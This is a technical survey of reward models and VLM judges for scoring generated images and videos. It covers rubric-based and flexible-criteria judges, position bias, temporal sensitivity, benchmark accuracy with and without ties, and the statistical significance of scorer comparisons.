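UnifiedReward-Think applies much the same criteria to every image. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the criteria should depend on the prompt. Its judge model, UnifiedReward-Flex, always uses three headings (match with the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics), but it chooses the detailed criteria under each to suit the prompt and images, and it can add headings. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin (a mythical animal), it added "Narrative & Interaction" to judge whether the picture showed the healing. It picks a winner under each heading and then an overall winner. "Personalized" refers to this adaptation, not to individual users' tastes.

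In one published critique, the prompt describes a smiling woman on the left of the frame, with a soft glow on her face. The judge gives image 1 a score of 9 for her position and image 2, which has her on the right, a score of 1. The scores are 8 and 2 for lighting, and 4 and 6 for skin texture. Every pair of scores in this critique adds up to 10, so the scores only rate the images relative to each other. An image with an 8 here may be worse than an image with a 4 in another comparison.

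Training started from a version of UnifiedReward-Think and had two stages. The model first learned to imitate 90,000 judgements by GPT-5.2, half on image pairs from HPDv3 and half on video pairs. Wang and colleagues then trained the model with DPO. It wrote two judgements for each new pair and was trained to favour the one with the correct verdict. If both were correct, GPT-5.2 chose the one with better reasoning and people checked its choice. If both were wrong, the researchers discarded both judgements.

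UnifiedReward-Flex picked the preferred image in 73.4% of pairs on GenAI-Bench and 69.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3% and 66.0% for UnifiedReward-Think. After only the first stage of training, its accuracy was 71.5% and 67.5%. The improvement may not come from the flexible criteria, because UnifiedReward-Flex also had extra training on judgements from a newer teacher, GPT-5.2. Training a second model on GPT-5.2 judgements with fixed criteria would be a fairer test, but the paper does not do this. The longer critiques also slow down fine-tuning. Each training step for FLUX.1-dev took 143 seconds with UnifiedReward-Flex as the reward, compared with 124 with UnifiedReward-Think and 109 with UnifiedReward.

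### Writing the rubric first

Other methods have a model write a rubric, a list of criteria, and then judge the images by it. *RubricRL* (2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write and select ten criteria for each prompt. The same model then marks an image 1 or 0 on each criterion, and the score is the average, so an image that meets seven criteria scores 0.7. The rubric resembles the checklists in TIFA and Arena-T2I Hard. This method gives each image its own score, but ten equally weighted marks allow only 11 possible scores, so ties are likely.

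*RubricRM* (2026) compares two images using weighted criteria. In one pass, the model writes the criteria, their weights and a description of each score level, then scores both images. The image with the higher weighted sum wins. Suppose faithfulness has a weight of 0.6 and realism 0.4. If image A scores 4 and 2 and image B scores 3 and 4, B wins by 3.4 to 3.2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A wins by 3.4 to 3.3. Readers can see and dispute the weights, but the model's choice of weights can decide a close comparison.

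*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) introduced a method, ARR, that improves an existing judge without changing its weights. It needs as few as 100 labelled pairs and works as follows:

1. A VLM sees a labelled pair and writes five candidate rubrics that explain the preference. Each criterion must be one that a reader could check on a single image.
2. A separate call checks whether each rubric leads to the labelled choice. About 87% pass immediately. The VLM revises the rest up to five times, and the method discards fewer than 4%.
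3. A language model merges the surviving rubrics into one, which becomes part of the judge's instructions.

The paper's abstract calls the rubrics prompt-specific, but the judge uses one merged rubric for a whole task, such as text-to-image generation. The check in the second step is also weak because it tests each rubric only on the pair that the rubric explains.

The merged rubric still helped on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 62.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 70.5% to 74.7% for GPT-5 and from 75.1% to 78.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rubric written by another model can also help. On HPDv3, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with one from the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B and 79.2% with its own.

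### Whether the reasons drive the verdict

A critique may sound convincing without having influenced the verdict. In LLaVA-Critic's comparison data, the verdict comes before the reason, so the reason can only justify a choice already made. UnifiedReward-Think writes its reasoning first, so the reasoning can affect the verdict, but the model could still pick a winner early and then write scores that support it.

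Wang and colleagues reply that their format prevents this. The model scores each image on several dimensions and adds up the scores, so they argue that a correct verdict also confirms the reasoning. The verdict does follow from the scores, but the scores may not reflect what is in the images. The GRPO reward checks only the format and the final answer, so a model can get the full reward with invented scores that favour the right image. The ramen critique has a related flaw. It lowers image 2's score on all three dimensions partly because the image focuses on the boy's face, so one observation counts three times.

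Leaving out the reasoning changes average accuracy only slightly, which also suggests that many verdicts don't depend on the reasoning. However, average accuracy doesn't measure how many individual verdicts change.

A more direct test is to change the criterion and see whether the verdict changes. *VisionQ* (2026) did this with VLMs that compare the outputs of computer vision methods. Training made a judge rely more on the images. Replacing the outputs with grey tiles lowered the trained judge's accuracy by 20 points and the original model's by 11. But changing the criterion altered fewer of the trained judge's answers than of the original model's. A judge can evidently become better at comparing images without becoming more sensitive to the criterion.

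Rubrics solve part of the problem. RubricRL and RubricRM use a formula to calculate the result from the rubric marks, so the two are always consistent. The marks can still be wrong, but a person can check each one against the image, which isn't possible with the single number from HPSv3.

### When the images swap places

A judge that compares images may favour the one in a particular position. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* measured this position bias by showing judges the HPDv3 test pairs in their original order and then swapped. The table shows accuracy in each order and the gap between them. The last two columns show the gap after adding a rubric, first without and then with human-chosen examples of preferences.

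| Judge | Original order | Swapped | Gap | Gap with rubric | Gap with rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 | 31.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 | 28.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 | 27.8 | 8.9 |

GPT-5 therefore changed its verdict on at least 32.6% of pairs when the images swapped places. The gap also implies that the original order usually puts the preferred image in the position that the judges favour. If the preferred images were evenly divided between the two positions, the bias would lower accuracy equally in both orders. GPT-5 would score 88.7% on a test that uses only the original order, although its average accuracy over both orders is 72.4%.

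Human examples raise Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy from 67.2% to 85.0%, well above HPSv3's 76.9%, even though HPSv3 was trained on more than a million pairs. These results need confirmation because the examples came from the same dataset as the test pairs.

Position bias also affects which image a user receives. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had VLMs choose the best of three or four images for 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries, then compared their choices with human ratings the VLMs had not seen. Each VLM saw the images in three different orders. Qwen3-VL-4B chose the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with about 28% for an unbiased judge, and its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of prompts. People rated how well its chosen images matched the prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. These images averaged 0.77, compared with 0.73 for random choices and 0.93 for the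 best images available. Choosing by CLIP similarity, which doesn't depend on the order, gave better results.

Taking a majority vote over the three orders raised the 4B judge's advantage over random choice from 0.039 to 0.065, but required three times as much compute. The judge made the same choice in all three orders on 121 prompts, where its advantage was 0.141. On the remaining prompts, it did worse than random. Using a second judge to confirm the choice made the results worse. On the 59 prompts where Qwen3-VL-4B and the weaker SmolVLM2 agreed, their choices were worse than random, probably because both models favour the first positions.

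Seo also tested a judge with 8 billion parameters, which had almost no position bias and beat CLIP. Requiring it to make the same choice in both image orders mostly discarded good choices. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-VL-8B has the largest gap in the HPDv3 test, and far more capable models such as GPT-5 also have large gaps. Developers therefore need to measure position bias for their own judge and task before deciding whether judging each comparison in both orders is worth the extra computation.

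## Scoring generated video

Most of these methods carry over to video, because a VLM can take several frames as a series of images. For video, the scorer must also judge how things move, whether the movement is physically plausible, and whether objects stay the same from one moment to the next.

### Averaging CLIP scores over frames

The usual CLIP-based method scores each frame against the prompt and takes the average. For a clip with frames I₁ to I_F and a caption C, *VidEdit* (2023), a paper on video editing, uses

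score = (1/F) × Σ max(100 × cos(I_j, C), 0),

where the cosine compares the CLIP embeddings of frame j and the caption. Suppose the prompt is "a glass falls off a table and breaks", and three frames show the glass on the table, in the air and in pieces. If they score 30, 26 and 28, the clip scores 28. Played backwards, with the pieces flying up and joining into a whole glass, it scores 28 again, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

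Averaging CLIP scores across frames also hides other errors. A ball may hang in the air for two seconds, or a coat may turn from red to blue, while every frame matches the prompt "a man in a coat throws a ball". If the prompt asks for a change, such as a green leaf turning red, no single frame can match all of it. *TC-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of such changes, found that frame-averaged CLIP similarity often gives low scores to videos that complete the change.

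Some developers add a second score, the average CLIP similarity between neighbouring frames. Unlike the frame-averaged score, it depends on the order of the frames, but a frozen picture gets the highest possible score. *VideoScore* (He, Jiang et al., 2024) compared both measures with human ratings of 760 videos. Similarity between neighbouring frames had a rank correlation of 0.29 with ratings of consistency over time and −0.34 with ratings of how much the video moved. The frame-averaged score had almost no correlation with ratings of how well the video matched its prompt, although it reached 0.35 on another dataset, EvalCrafter.

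Encoding the whole clip at once doesn't necessarily make a scorer sensitive to frame order. X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video, produces one embedding per clip. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) tested it on 168 clips of human actions and found an average similarity to the text of 0.2429 with the frames in order and 0.2430 with the frames shuffled.

### VideoScore and VideoScore2: ratings

For VideoScore, 20 raters judged 33,600 short clips from 11 generators on visual quality, consistency over time, amount of motion, match with the prompt and factual consistency (agreement with common sense and known facts). He et al. added 4,000 real videos and gave them the top rating of 4 on every aspect. An output layer on the VLM Mantis-Idefics2-8B returns five scores, one per aspect, and training minimises their squared distance from the human ratings.

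On held-out videos, these numbers had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o. A version that wrote its ratings as text did about as well (0.77). But on GenAI-Bench, the text version picked the better of two videos 59.0% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the version with the output layer, probably because its whole-number ratings produced many ties.

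The labels for physical plausibility are less reliable than the high correlation suggests. In a trial, several raters judged the same 100 videos, and their agreement on factual consistency was no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of −0.09).

The successor, *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), writes a long analysis before rating a video from 1 to 5 on visual quality, match with the prompt and physical consistency. It was trained on 27,168 rated videos, along with reasons that Claude Sonnet 4 expanded from annotators' short comments. Training then continued with GRPO, which gave the full reward only if all three ratings matched the human ones, and none if any rating was off by two or more. On its own test set, VideoScore2 matched the human rating exactly 44.4% of the time and came within one point 90.8% of the time.

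The reasons helped with rating single videos but not with choosing between two. Before the GRPO stage, a model trained with reasons matched 39.8% of human ratings, while a model trained without them matched 32.2%. On VideoGen-RewardBench, a set of video pairs, the model trained without reasons scored higher, at 54.7% compared with 50.8%.

### VideoReward: three scores and an allowance for ties

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* that scorers trained on short, low-resolution clips misjudge newer videos. They collected 182,000 pairs from 108,000 videos, which were three to six seconds long and came from 12 generators. Annotators picked the better video in each pair, or declared a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. The resulting scorer, VideoReward, uses the small VLM Qwen2-VL-2B and gives each of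 these three qualities its own score.

The model produces each score at a marker placed in its input. The markers for visual and motion quality come after the video but before the prompt, so the prompt can't affect these two scores. The marker for text alignment comes after the prompt.

To learn from ties, VideoReward extends the Bradley–Terry model with a constant θ greater than 1:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ e^(r_B)).

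The formula for B swaps the two scores, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Liu and colleagues set θ to 5. If the scores are equal, A and B each have a 1/6 probability of winning, and the probability of a tie is 2/3. If A scores 3 points higher, the probabilities are 0.80 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.19 for a tie. Training on a pair labelled as a tie therefore pulls the two scores together, whereas ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not use such pairs. Allowing for ties hardly changed accuracy on pairs with a clear winner, but it raised accuracy on visual quality from 52.3% to 60.5% when ties counted as a third possible answer.

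The same annotators had also rated each video from 1 to 5, so the two kinds of label could be tested against each other. On pairs with a clear winner in motion quality, a model trained on the comparisons picked the winner 73.5% of the time, and one trained on the ratings did so 65.6% of the time. Comparisons can capture slight differences between videos that receive the same rating.

### VisionReward: 64 questions and a weighted sum

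Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, applied the checklist idea to quality as well as faithfulness. Their video scorer asks 64 yes/no questions grouped into nine dimensions: alignment, composition, quality, fidelity, safety, stability, dynamics, physics and preservation of shape. They fine-tuned the VLM CogVLM2-Video on annotators' answers, of which they had collected 2 million for 33,000 videos. The score is a weighted sum,

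R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄,

where x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Logistic regression on 1,795 human-labelled pairs sets the weights so that σ(R_A − R_B) predicts which video people prefer.

The example below uses five questions and made-up weights.

| Question | Dimension | Weight | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the video match the prompt? | alignment | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| Is the movement smooth? | stability | 0.6 | yes | no |
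| Is the camera stable? | stability | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| Does the motion obey physical laws? | physics | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Are the details refined? | fidelity | 0.4 | no | yes |
| **Score** | | | **2.1** | **1.4** |

The difference of 0.7 gives a predicted probability of 0.67 that people prefer video A. A user can also see why, because video B gains 0.4 for its details but loses 0.6 for jerky movement and 0.5 for breaking physical laws. Adding the weights within a dimension gives partial scores, such as 0.8 and 0.2 for stability.

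The weights are harder to interpret than the answers. If two questions nearly always get the same answer, the regression can divide the weight between them in many ways and still make almost the same predictions. A small weight therefore doesn't prove that people care little about that quality, especially when the regression fits 64 weights to 1,795 pairs.

| Scorer | Human judgements | Backbone | Output |
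|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | ratings of 33,600 videos, plus 4,000 real videos | Mantis-Idefics2-8B | five ratings |
| VideoScore2 | ratings of 27,168 videos | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | three ratings with reasons |
| VideoReward | 182,000 pairs | Qwen2-VL-2B | three scores |
| VisionReward | 2 million answers on 33,000 videos, plus 1,795 pairs | CogVLM2-Video | 64 answers and a weighted sum |

Developers also adapt image scorers for video. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) uses HPSv3's training method with a newer VLM, Qwen3.5, to build separate scorers for a video's aesthetics and how well it matches the prompt.

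### Accuracy with and without ties

The video part of GenAI-Bench has 1,891 pairs of clips, about two seconds long, mostly from early generators. VideoGen-RewardBench has 26,457 pairs of four- to six-second clips from 12 newer generators. Liu and colleagues built VideoGen-RewardBench and VideoReward, and tested the scorers on both benchmarks.

| Scorer | GenAI-Bench, with ties | GenAI-Bench, without ties | VideoGen-RewardBench, with ties | VideoGen-RewardBench, without ties |
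|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 33.7% | 49.8% | 41.9% | 50.3% |
| VideoScore | 49.0% | 71.7% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| VisionReward | 51.6% | 72.4% | 56.8% | 67.6% |
| VideoReward | 49.4% | 72.9% | 61.3% | 73.6% |

VideoScore does well on clips similar to its training clips but no better than chance on newer ones. Its score of 71.7% on GenAI-Bench is well below the 78.5% reported in its own paper. VideoReward's GenAI-Bench result uses only its text-alignment score, because the benchmark's clips are older and differ too much in quality and motion from VideoReward's training data.

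Accuracy "without ties" leaves out the pairs that people rated equal. Accuracy "with ties" keeps them, and counts a scorer as predicting a tie when its two scores differ by less than some threshold. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each scorer its highest accuracy on the test itself, which inflates all the results. Figures with ties are comparable only if they use the same rule for declaring a tie. He and colleagues used a different rule, declaring a tie when scores differed by less than 5% of the scale, and measured 59.7% for VideoReward, 51.5% for VideoScore2 and 16.8% for the original VideoScore on VideoGen-RewardBench.

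Accuracy with ties needs to be compared with the accuracy of random scores. For motion quality on VideoGen-RewardBench, VideoReward reaches 66.0% with ties, but random scores reach 59.1%, evidently because about 59% of the pairs are ties and random scores do best with a threshold that labels every pair a tie.

Image scorers applied to individual frames judge video better than one might expect, given that they ignore frame order. In tests by Xu and colleagues, PickScore was right on 75.4% of GenAI-Bench pairs, excluding ties, and VisionReward on 74.4%. On their own benchmark of six-second clips, VisionReward scored 72.1%, while the best image scorer, HPSv2, scored 62.5%. Clip length may not fully explain the gap, since these clips came from the same three generators as VisionReward's generated training videos.

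VideoReward's direct successors show little progress on these benchmarks in results from 2026. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained VideoReward further. The new version scored 73.3% on VideoGen-RewardBench without ties, against 73.2% for the original, and 68.2% on GenAI-Bench, against 69.9%. They found that two newer versions of UnifiedReward lead both benchmarks. UnifiedReward's first version had already reached 79.3% on VideoGen-RewardBench.

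General-purpose VLMs have become competitive too. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tested them on its own set of video pairs. Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking compared the two videos in each pair directly and agreed with people 74.4% of the time, excluding ties, which was more often than any judge that scored the videos separately.

A scorer may do well on either of the two older benchmarks just by recognising the stronger generator, as on HPDv3. Li and colleagues could predict 74.1% of the labels on GenAI-Bench, and up to 78.2% on other preference benchmarks, knowing only which two generators had made each pair.

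### Changing one property at a time

To remove this shortcut, Li and colleagues made pairs by changing one property of a generated video. For example, they cut a clip into six segments and reordered them, or held frames so that the motion stuttered. The original is always the better video, so the pairs need no preference labels. People checked a sample of each kind. The table shows how often scorers preferred the original, with ties counted as errors.

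| Change | VideoReward | UnifiedReward-2.0 | PickScore | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments in a different order | 60.8% | 52.6% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 100% |
| Stuttering motion | 71.6% | 54.3% | 54.2% | 64.7% | 93% |
| One attribute of the prompt changed | 74.1% | 71.7% | 78.0% | 71.4% | 98% |
| Same prompt, smaller generator | 77.9% | 86.7% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 98% |

VLM scorers have only partly fixed the weakness of frame averaging, because they can receive frames in order and still make little use of the order. PickScore rates frames separately, so if it used every frame, it would give a clip and its shuffled copy the same score. It preferred the original in 45.0% of pairs, presumably because of which frames were sampled. VisionReward preferred the original in only 27.7% of pairs, partly because two similar clips often get the same answers to its 64 questions. Excluding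 ties raises its figure to 47.4%, which is still no better than guessing.

Training on such pairs helps, much as captions with one false detail help image scorers. Two models trained on 160,000 constructed pairs preferred the original order 84.9% and 89.5% of the time on new prompts. One of them was trained without human preference labels, yet it reached 71.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a video generator separately with this label-free scorer and with VideoReward, and had people compare the results. The label-free scorer's version won 55.4% of its comparisons, and VideoReward's won 43.3%.

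### How many frames a scorer sees

VLM scorers usually receive only a small sample of a clip's frames. VideoReward samples two frames per second and shrinks them to about 448 × 448 pixels. It therefore receives 10 of the 120 frames in a five-second clip at 24 frames per second. If a hand has a sixth finger for only 0.2 seconds, the error can fall entirely between two sampled frames and be missed.

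Other scorers take a fixed number of frames, whatever the clip's length. Eight frames are about 0.6 seconds apart in a five-second clip and 2.5 seconds apart in a 20-second one. Liu and colleagues found that sampling frames at a constant interval gave better judgements of motion, particularly when clips varied in length.

Extra frames help more with some faults than with others. Li and colleagues gave 11 models between 4 and 48 frames, up to each model's limit. With its best number of frames, VideoReward detected stuttering 82.3% of the time, 24.6 points more than with four. GPT-4.1 gained 18.9 points. On shuffled clips, VideoReward rose by 16.9 points to 66.1%, but GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1. Closely spaced samples make the repeated frames in a stutter easy to spot, but detecting a shuffle requires relating frames that are far apart.

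The computation for frame-averaged CLIP grows in proportion to the number of frames, but in a VLM it can grow faster. If each frame adds 256 tokens, going from 10 frames to 48 raises the total from 2,560 tokens to 12,288. Much of the VLM's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, here 4.8 times, but attention compares tokens in pairs, and the number of pairs grows about 23 times. Halving the width and height of the frames would cut the tokens per frame to a quarter, but the VLM would miss small defects.

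## Testing scorers against human preferences

Published comparisons of image scorers mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which a scorer gives the higher score to the image people preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. The gap between two scorers can vary widely across test sets. HPSv3 beats PickScore by 11.3 points on HPDv3, which HPSv3's developers built, but by only 1.6 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which a separate group built.

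### Results on four test sets

| Scorer | ImageReward | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 57.1% | 48.6% | – | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 58.6% | – | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 65.3% | 68.8% | 54.7% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 65.6% | 70.0% | 58.6% |
| MPS | 67.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.9% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | – | – | 72.8% | 65.5% |
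| UnifiedReward-Flex | – | – | 73.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | – | – | 60.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | – | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | – | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 74.4% |

Ma and colleagues measured the trained scorers on ImageReward and HPDv3. MPS, a CLIP-based scorer trained on 918,000 comparisons, narrowly beats HPSv3 on ImageReward. The ImageReward results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Do, Yoon and colleagues, in *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*. *RubricRM* supplies the GenAI-Bench column and both UnifiedReward results on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The other results in the last column come from the benchmark's developers, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*.

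The ranking of general-purpose models and trained scorers changes from one benchmark to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 5.0 points behind HPSv3 on ImageReward and 3.1 points behind on GenAI-Bench, but 10.3 points ahead on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Each scorer's training data, the age of the images, how developers filtered the pairs, and chance all help explain such differences.

### The advantage of familiar data

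Scorers do best on test pairs that resemble their training pairs. The versions of HPSv3's model that Ma and colleagues trained on single older datasets show the effect without any change of architecture:

| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| HPDv2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |

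Each version does best on the dataset it was trained on, beating the next best by 1.8 to 6.2 points. Training and test pairs from one dataset share kinds of prompts, generators and annotation rules, and a scorer can learn all of these. This advantage is larger than many gaps that papers present as progress.

Training a scorer on pairs from a dataset helps developers whose images and users resemble those in the dataset. Other developers should get a better estimate of the scorer's accuracy from a test set made by an unrelated group. HPSv3's training data included pairs from all four datasets in Ma and colleagues' tests, so GenAI-Bench and Multimodal RewardBench 2 are fairer tests of it.

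### Older and newer images

ImageReward's pairs date from 2023 and GenAI-Bench's from 2024. Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses newer generators, including GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Hu and colleagues suggest that preference-trained scorers lose accuracy on this benchmark because they learned from images from earlier generators.

That is plausible, but the prompts changed too. Hu and colleagues took their prompts from five existing benchmarks, some of which test reasoning or text rendering, and chose ones that are difficult for strong generators. A large VLM may be better at checking whether an image meets such a prompt, however old the generator is. Separating the two explanations would require running the old prompts through new generators and collecting new human labels.

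Hu and colleagues also credit preference training with a gain of 9.4 points, but most of that gain may come from no longer asking a small VLM to write out which of two images is better. The VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 50.4% when it compares images directly, and UnifiedReward scores 59.8%. They also report that VQAScore, which uses the same VLM with no preference training, scores 58.3%. HPSv3, at 60.2%, is only 1.9 points better than VQAScore.

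### Filtering, disagreement and ties

Hu and colleagues filtered their pairs twice. They first had nine VLMs judge every pair in both orders, and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the judgements agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the images in each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which generator had made them. Hu and colleagues removed a pair if the annotators' ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was too close to the middle, or if the majority vote was a tie. This left about half of the annotated pairs, with 1,000 for text-to-image generation. Annotators agreed on 95.3% of them.

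The remaining pairs are clear to people but difficult for models. The filter may have lowered the scores of the models it used, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it removed pairs that tended to be easy for them. It did not use PickScore, HPSv3 or Gemini 3 Pro.

Filtering a test set for human agreement usually raises a scorer's accuracy because it removes close pairs. Suppose a scorer is right on 80% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones. It will score 75% on a test set in which 80% of the pairs are clear, and 65% on one in which 40% are clear.

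*RubricRM* found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, so it had three experts relabel the pairs and kept only those where all three agreed with one another and with the original label. On this subset, PickScore's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.2%, HPSv3's from 70.9% to 81.0%, and that of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 from 64.2% to 74.2%. The filtering removed close calls as well as mistakes, so these gains don't measure how many labels were wrong.

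Ties can also lower a judge's accuracy. Hu and colleagues removed the pairs that people had tied, so a judge that declares a tie on their benchmark is always wrong. If a judge ties on 10% of pairs and is right on 70% of the rest, its accuracy is 63%. Breaking its ties at random would raise this to 68%. Scorers that return finely graded scores largely avoid this penalty. Pick-a-Pic gives partial credit for ties, so its percentages can't be compared with those from test sets that leave ties out.

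The share of pairs in which both images come from the same generator matters too. It is about 57% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and judges are less accurate on these pairs:

| Judge | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% |

Two images from the same generator are usually closer in quality than two from different generators. Results on same-generator pairs are the better guide to choosing a scorer for best-of-n selection or fine-tuning.

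### How large a gap has to be

HPSv3 scores 1.6 points higher than PickScore on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a difference of 16 pairs out of 1,000. The benchmark counts each pair twice, once in each order, but a scorer that rates images separately gives the same answer both times, so the sample is still 1,000. Both scorers judged the same pairs, so the comparison depends only on those where one was right and the other wrong.

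Suppose the two scorers disagreed on 300 pairs, so that exactly one was right on each. HPSv3 would have been right on 158 of them and PickScore on 142. The standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about √300 / 1,000, or 1.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval for HPSv3's lead would run from −1.8 to +5.0 points. PickScore could easily be the better scorer on pairs of this kind. The lead would be statistically significant only if the scorers disagreed on 66 pairs or fewer, which is implausible for two such different models with accuracies near 60%.

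The 0.7-point lead of MPS over HPSv3 on ImageReward is also not significant, even with 6,399 test pairs. By the same method, the lead is about one standard error if the scorers again differ on 30% of pairs. Even this overstates the evidence, because the pairs come from only 2,720 images and 466 prompts. Each image therefore appears in several pairs, and one unusual prompt can affect about 14 of them.

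Larger gaps are statistically significant. UnifiedReward-Flex leads HPSv3 by 9.0 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which is about four standard errors even if the two scorers' mistakes are unrelated.

Results also vary between papers. Hu and colleagues report 58.6% for PickScore on this benchmark, while *RubricRM* reports 57.6%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on Multimodal RewardBench 2, *RubricRM* reports 74.4% and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports 75.1%. The 74.4% may not be a new measurement, since *RubricRM*'s results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on image generation and image editing both match those Hu and colleagues published for the older Gemini 3 Pro. *RubricRM* also reports two different results, 70.7% and 72.5%, for the same untrained Qwen3.5-9B on its relabelled GenAI-Bench pairs.

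### Ranking whole generators

A scorer that often misjudges individual pairs of images can still rank generators well. Ma and colleagues ran 11 generators on 12,000 prompts and compared each scorer's ranking of the generators with people's. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and the Kendall coefficient, which depends on how many pairs of generators are in the same order in both rankings.

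| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy on HPDv3 | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 0.94 | 0.82 |

HPSv2 picks the wrong image in about a third of pairs but ranks the generators much as people do. Both can be true because the ranking averages scores over many prompts. Suppose generator A's images score 0.5 higher than generator B's on average, and the difference on a single prompt varies with a standard deviation of 3. A's image then scores higher on only 57% of prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is 3/√1,000, or about 0.095, so A's lead is more than five standard errors and the scorer will almost certainly rank A first.

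Averaging scores doesn't remove a consistent bias toward one generator's style, which is probably why CLIP does so badly. It also doesn't help when a scorer barely distinguishes between good generators. HPSv2 gave identical scores to Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev, and PickScore had trouble with generators in the middle of the range.

HPSv3's Kendall coefficient means that it ranks about 91% of pairs of generators in the same order as people did. With only 11 generators, though, the correlations are imprecise. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.77 to 0.99 for HPSv3's Spearman correlation and from 0.55 to 0.97 for HPSv2's. The thousands of prompts don't narrow these intervals, because each generator counts as one observation. HPSv3 also had an advantage because its training data included images from seven of the generators.

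### Choosing the best image

Ma and colleagues' user study tested a multi-step image generation procedure, though it is often read as a test of choosing the best image. For each prompt, a scorer first rated several images from each of four generators and picked the generator with the highest average. That generator then made a batch of images, and the scorer picked the best one. The procedure then added noise to that image and used it as the starting point for the next batch. After four such rounds, the highest-scoring image overall became the result.

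Across 100 prompts, people preferred the image produced with HPSv3 to the one produced with ImageReward 87% of the time. They also clearly preferred HPSv3's images to those produced with PickScore and HPSv2. If the 100 comparisons with ImageReward were independent, the 95% interval for the 87% figure is about 79% to 92%, so chance is unlikely to explain the preference.

HPSv3 may have won by choosing a better generator at the start, by choosing better images later, or both. The repeated rounds also amplify each scorer's preferences more than a single choice would, and the images PickScore selected ended up with oversaturated colours. Ma and colleagues chose the number of rounds based on when HPSv3's score stopped rising, which may have favoured HPSv3. The study is good evidence for using HPSv3 in this kind of loop, but weaker evidence for using it to pick one of several images from a fixed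 generator.

Hu and colleagues tested image selection more directly by having seven VLM judges each pick one of eight candidates through a knockout tournament. Judges that were more accurate on Multimodal RewardBench 2 tended to pick better images, with a correlation above 0.8. With GPT-5 as the judge, the score of images from the generator FLUX rose from 73% to 79%.

All seven judges were general-purpose VLMs, so the correlation may not hold for PickScore or HPSv3. The quality scores and the preference pairs in the first table came from two different benchmarks, both called GenAI-Bench.

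Asking a judge the same question nine times and taking the majority vote raised the average accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by about 1 point across the benchmark's four tasks. It did not help the Qwen3-VL models.

### Building training pairs

A scorer can also label data for fine-tuning. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine scorers in this role for inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of an image. For each prompt and masked image, an inpainting model made 16 candidates. The highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair, and DPO fine-tuned the model on these pairs, with only the scorer differing between runs.

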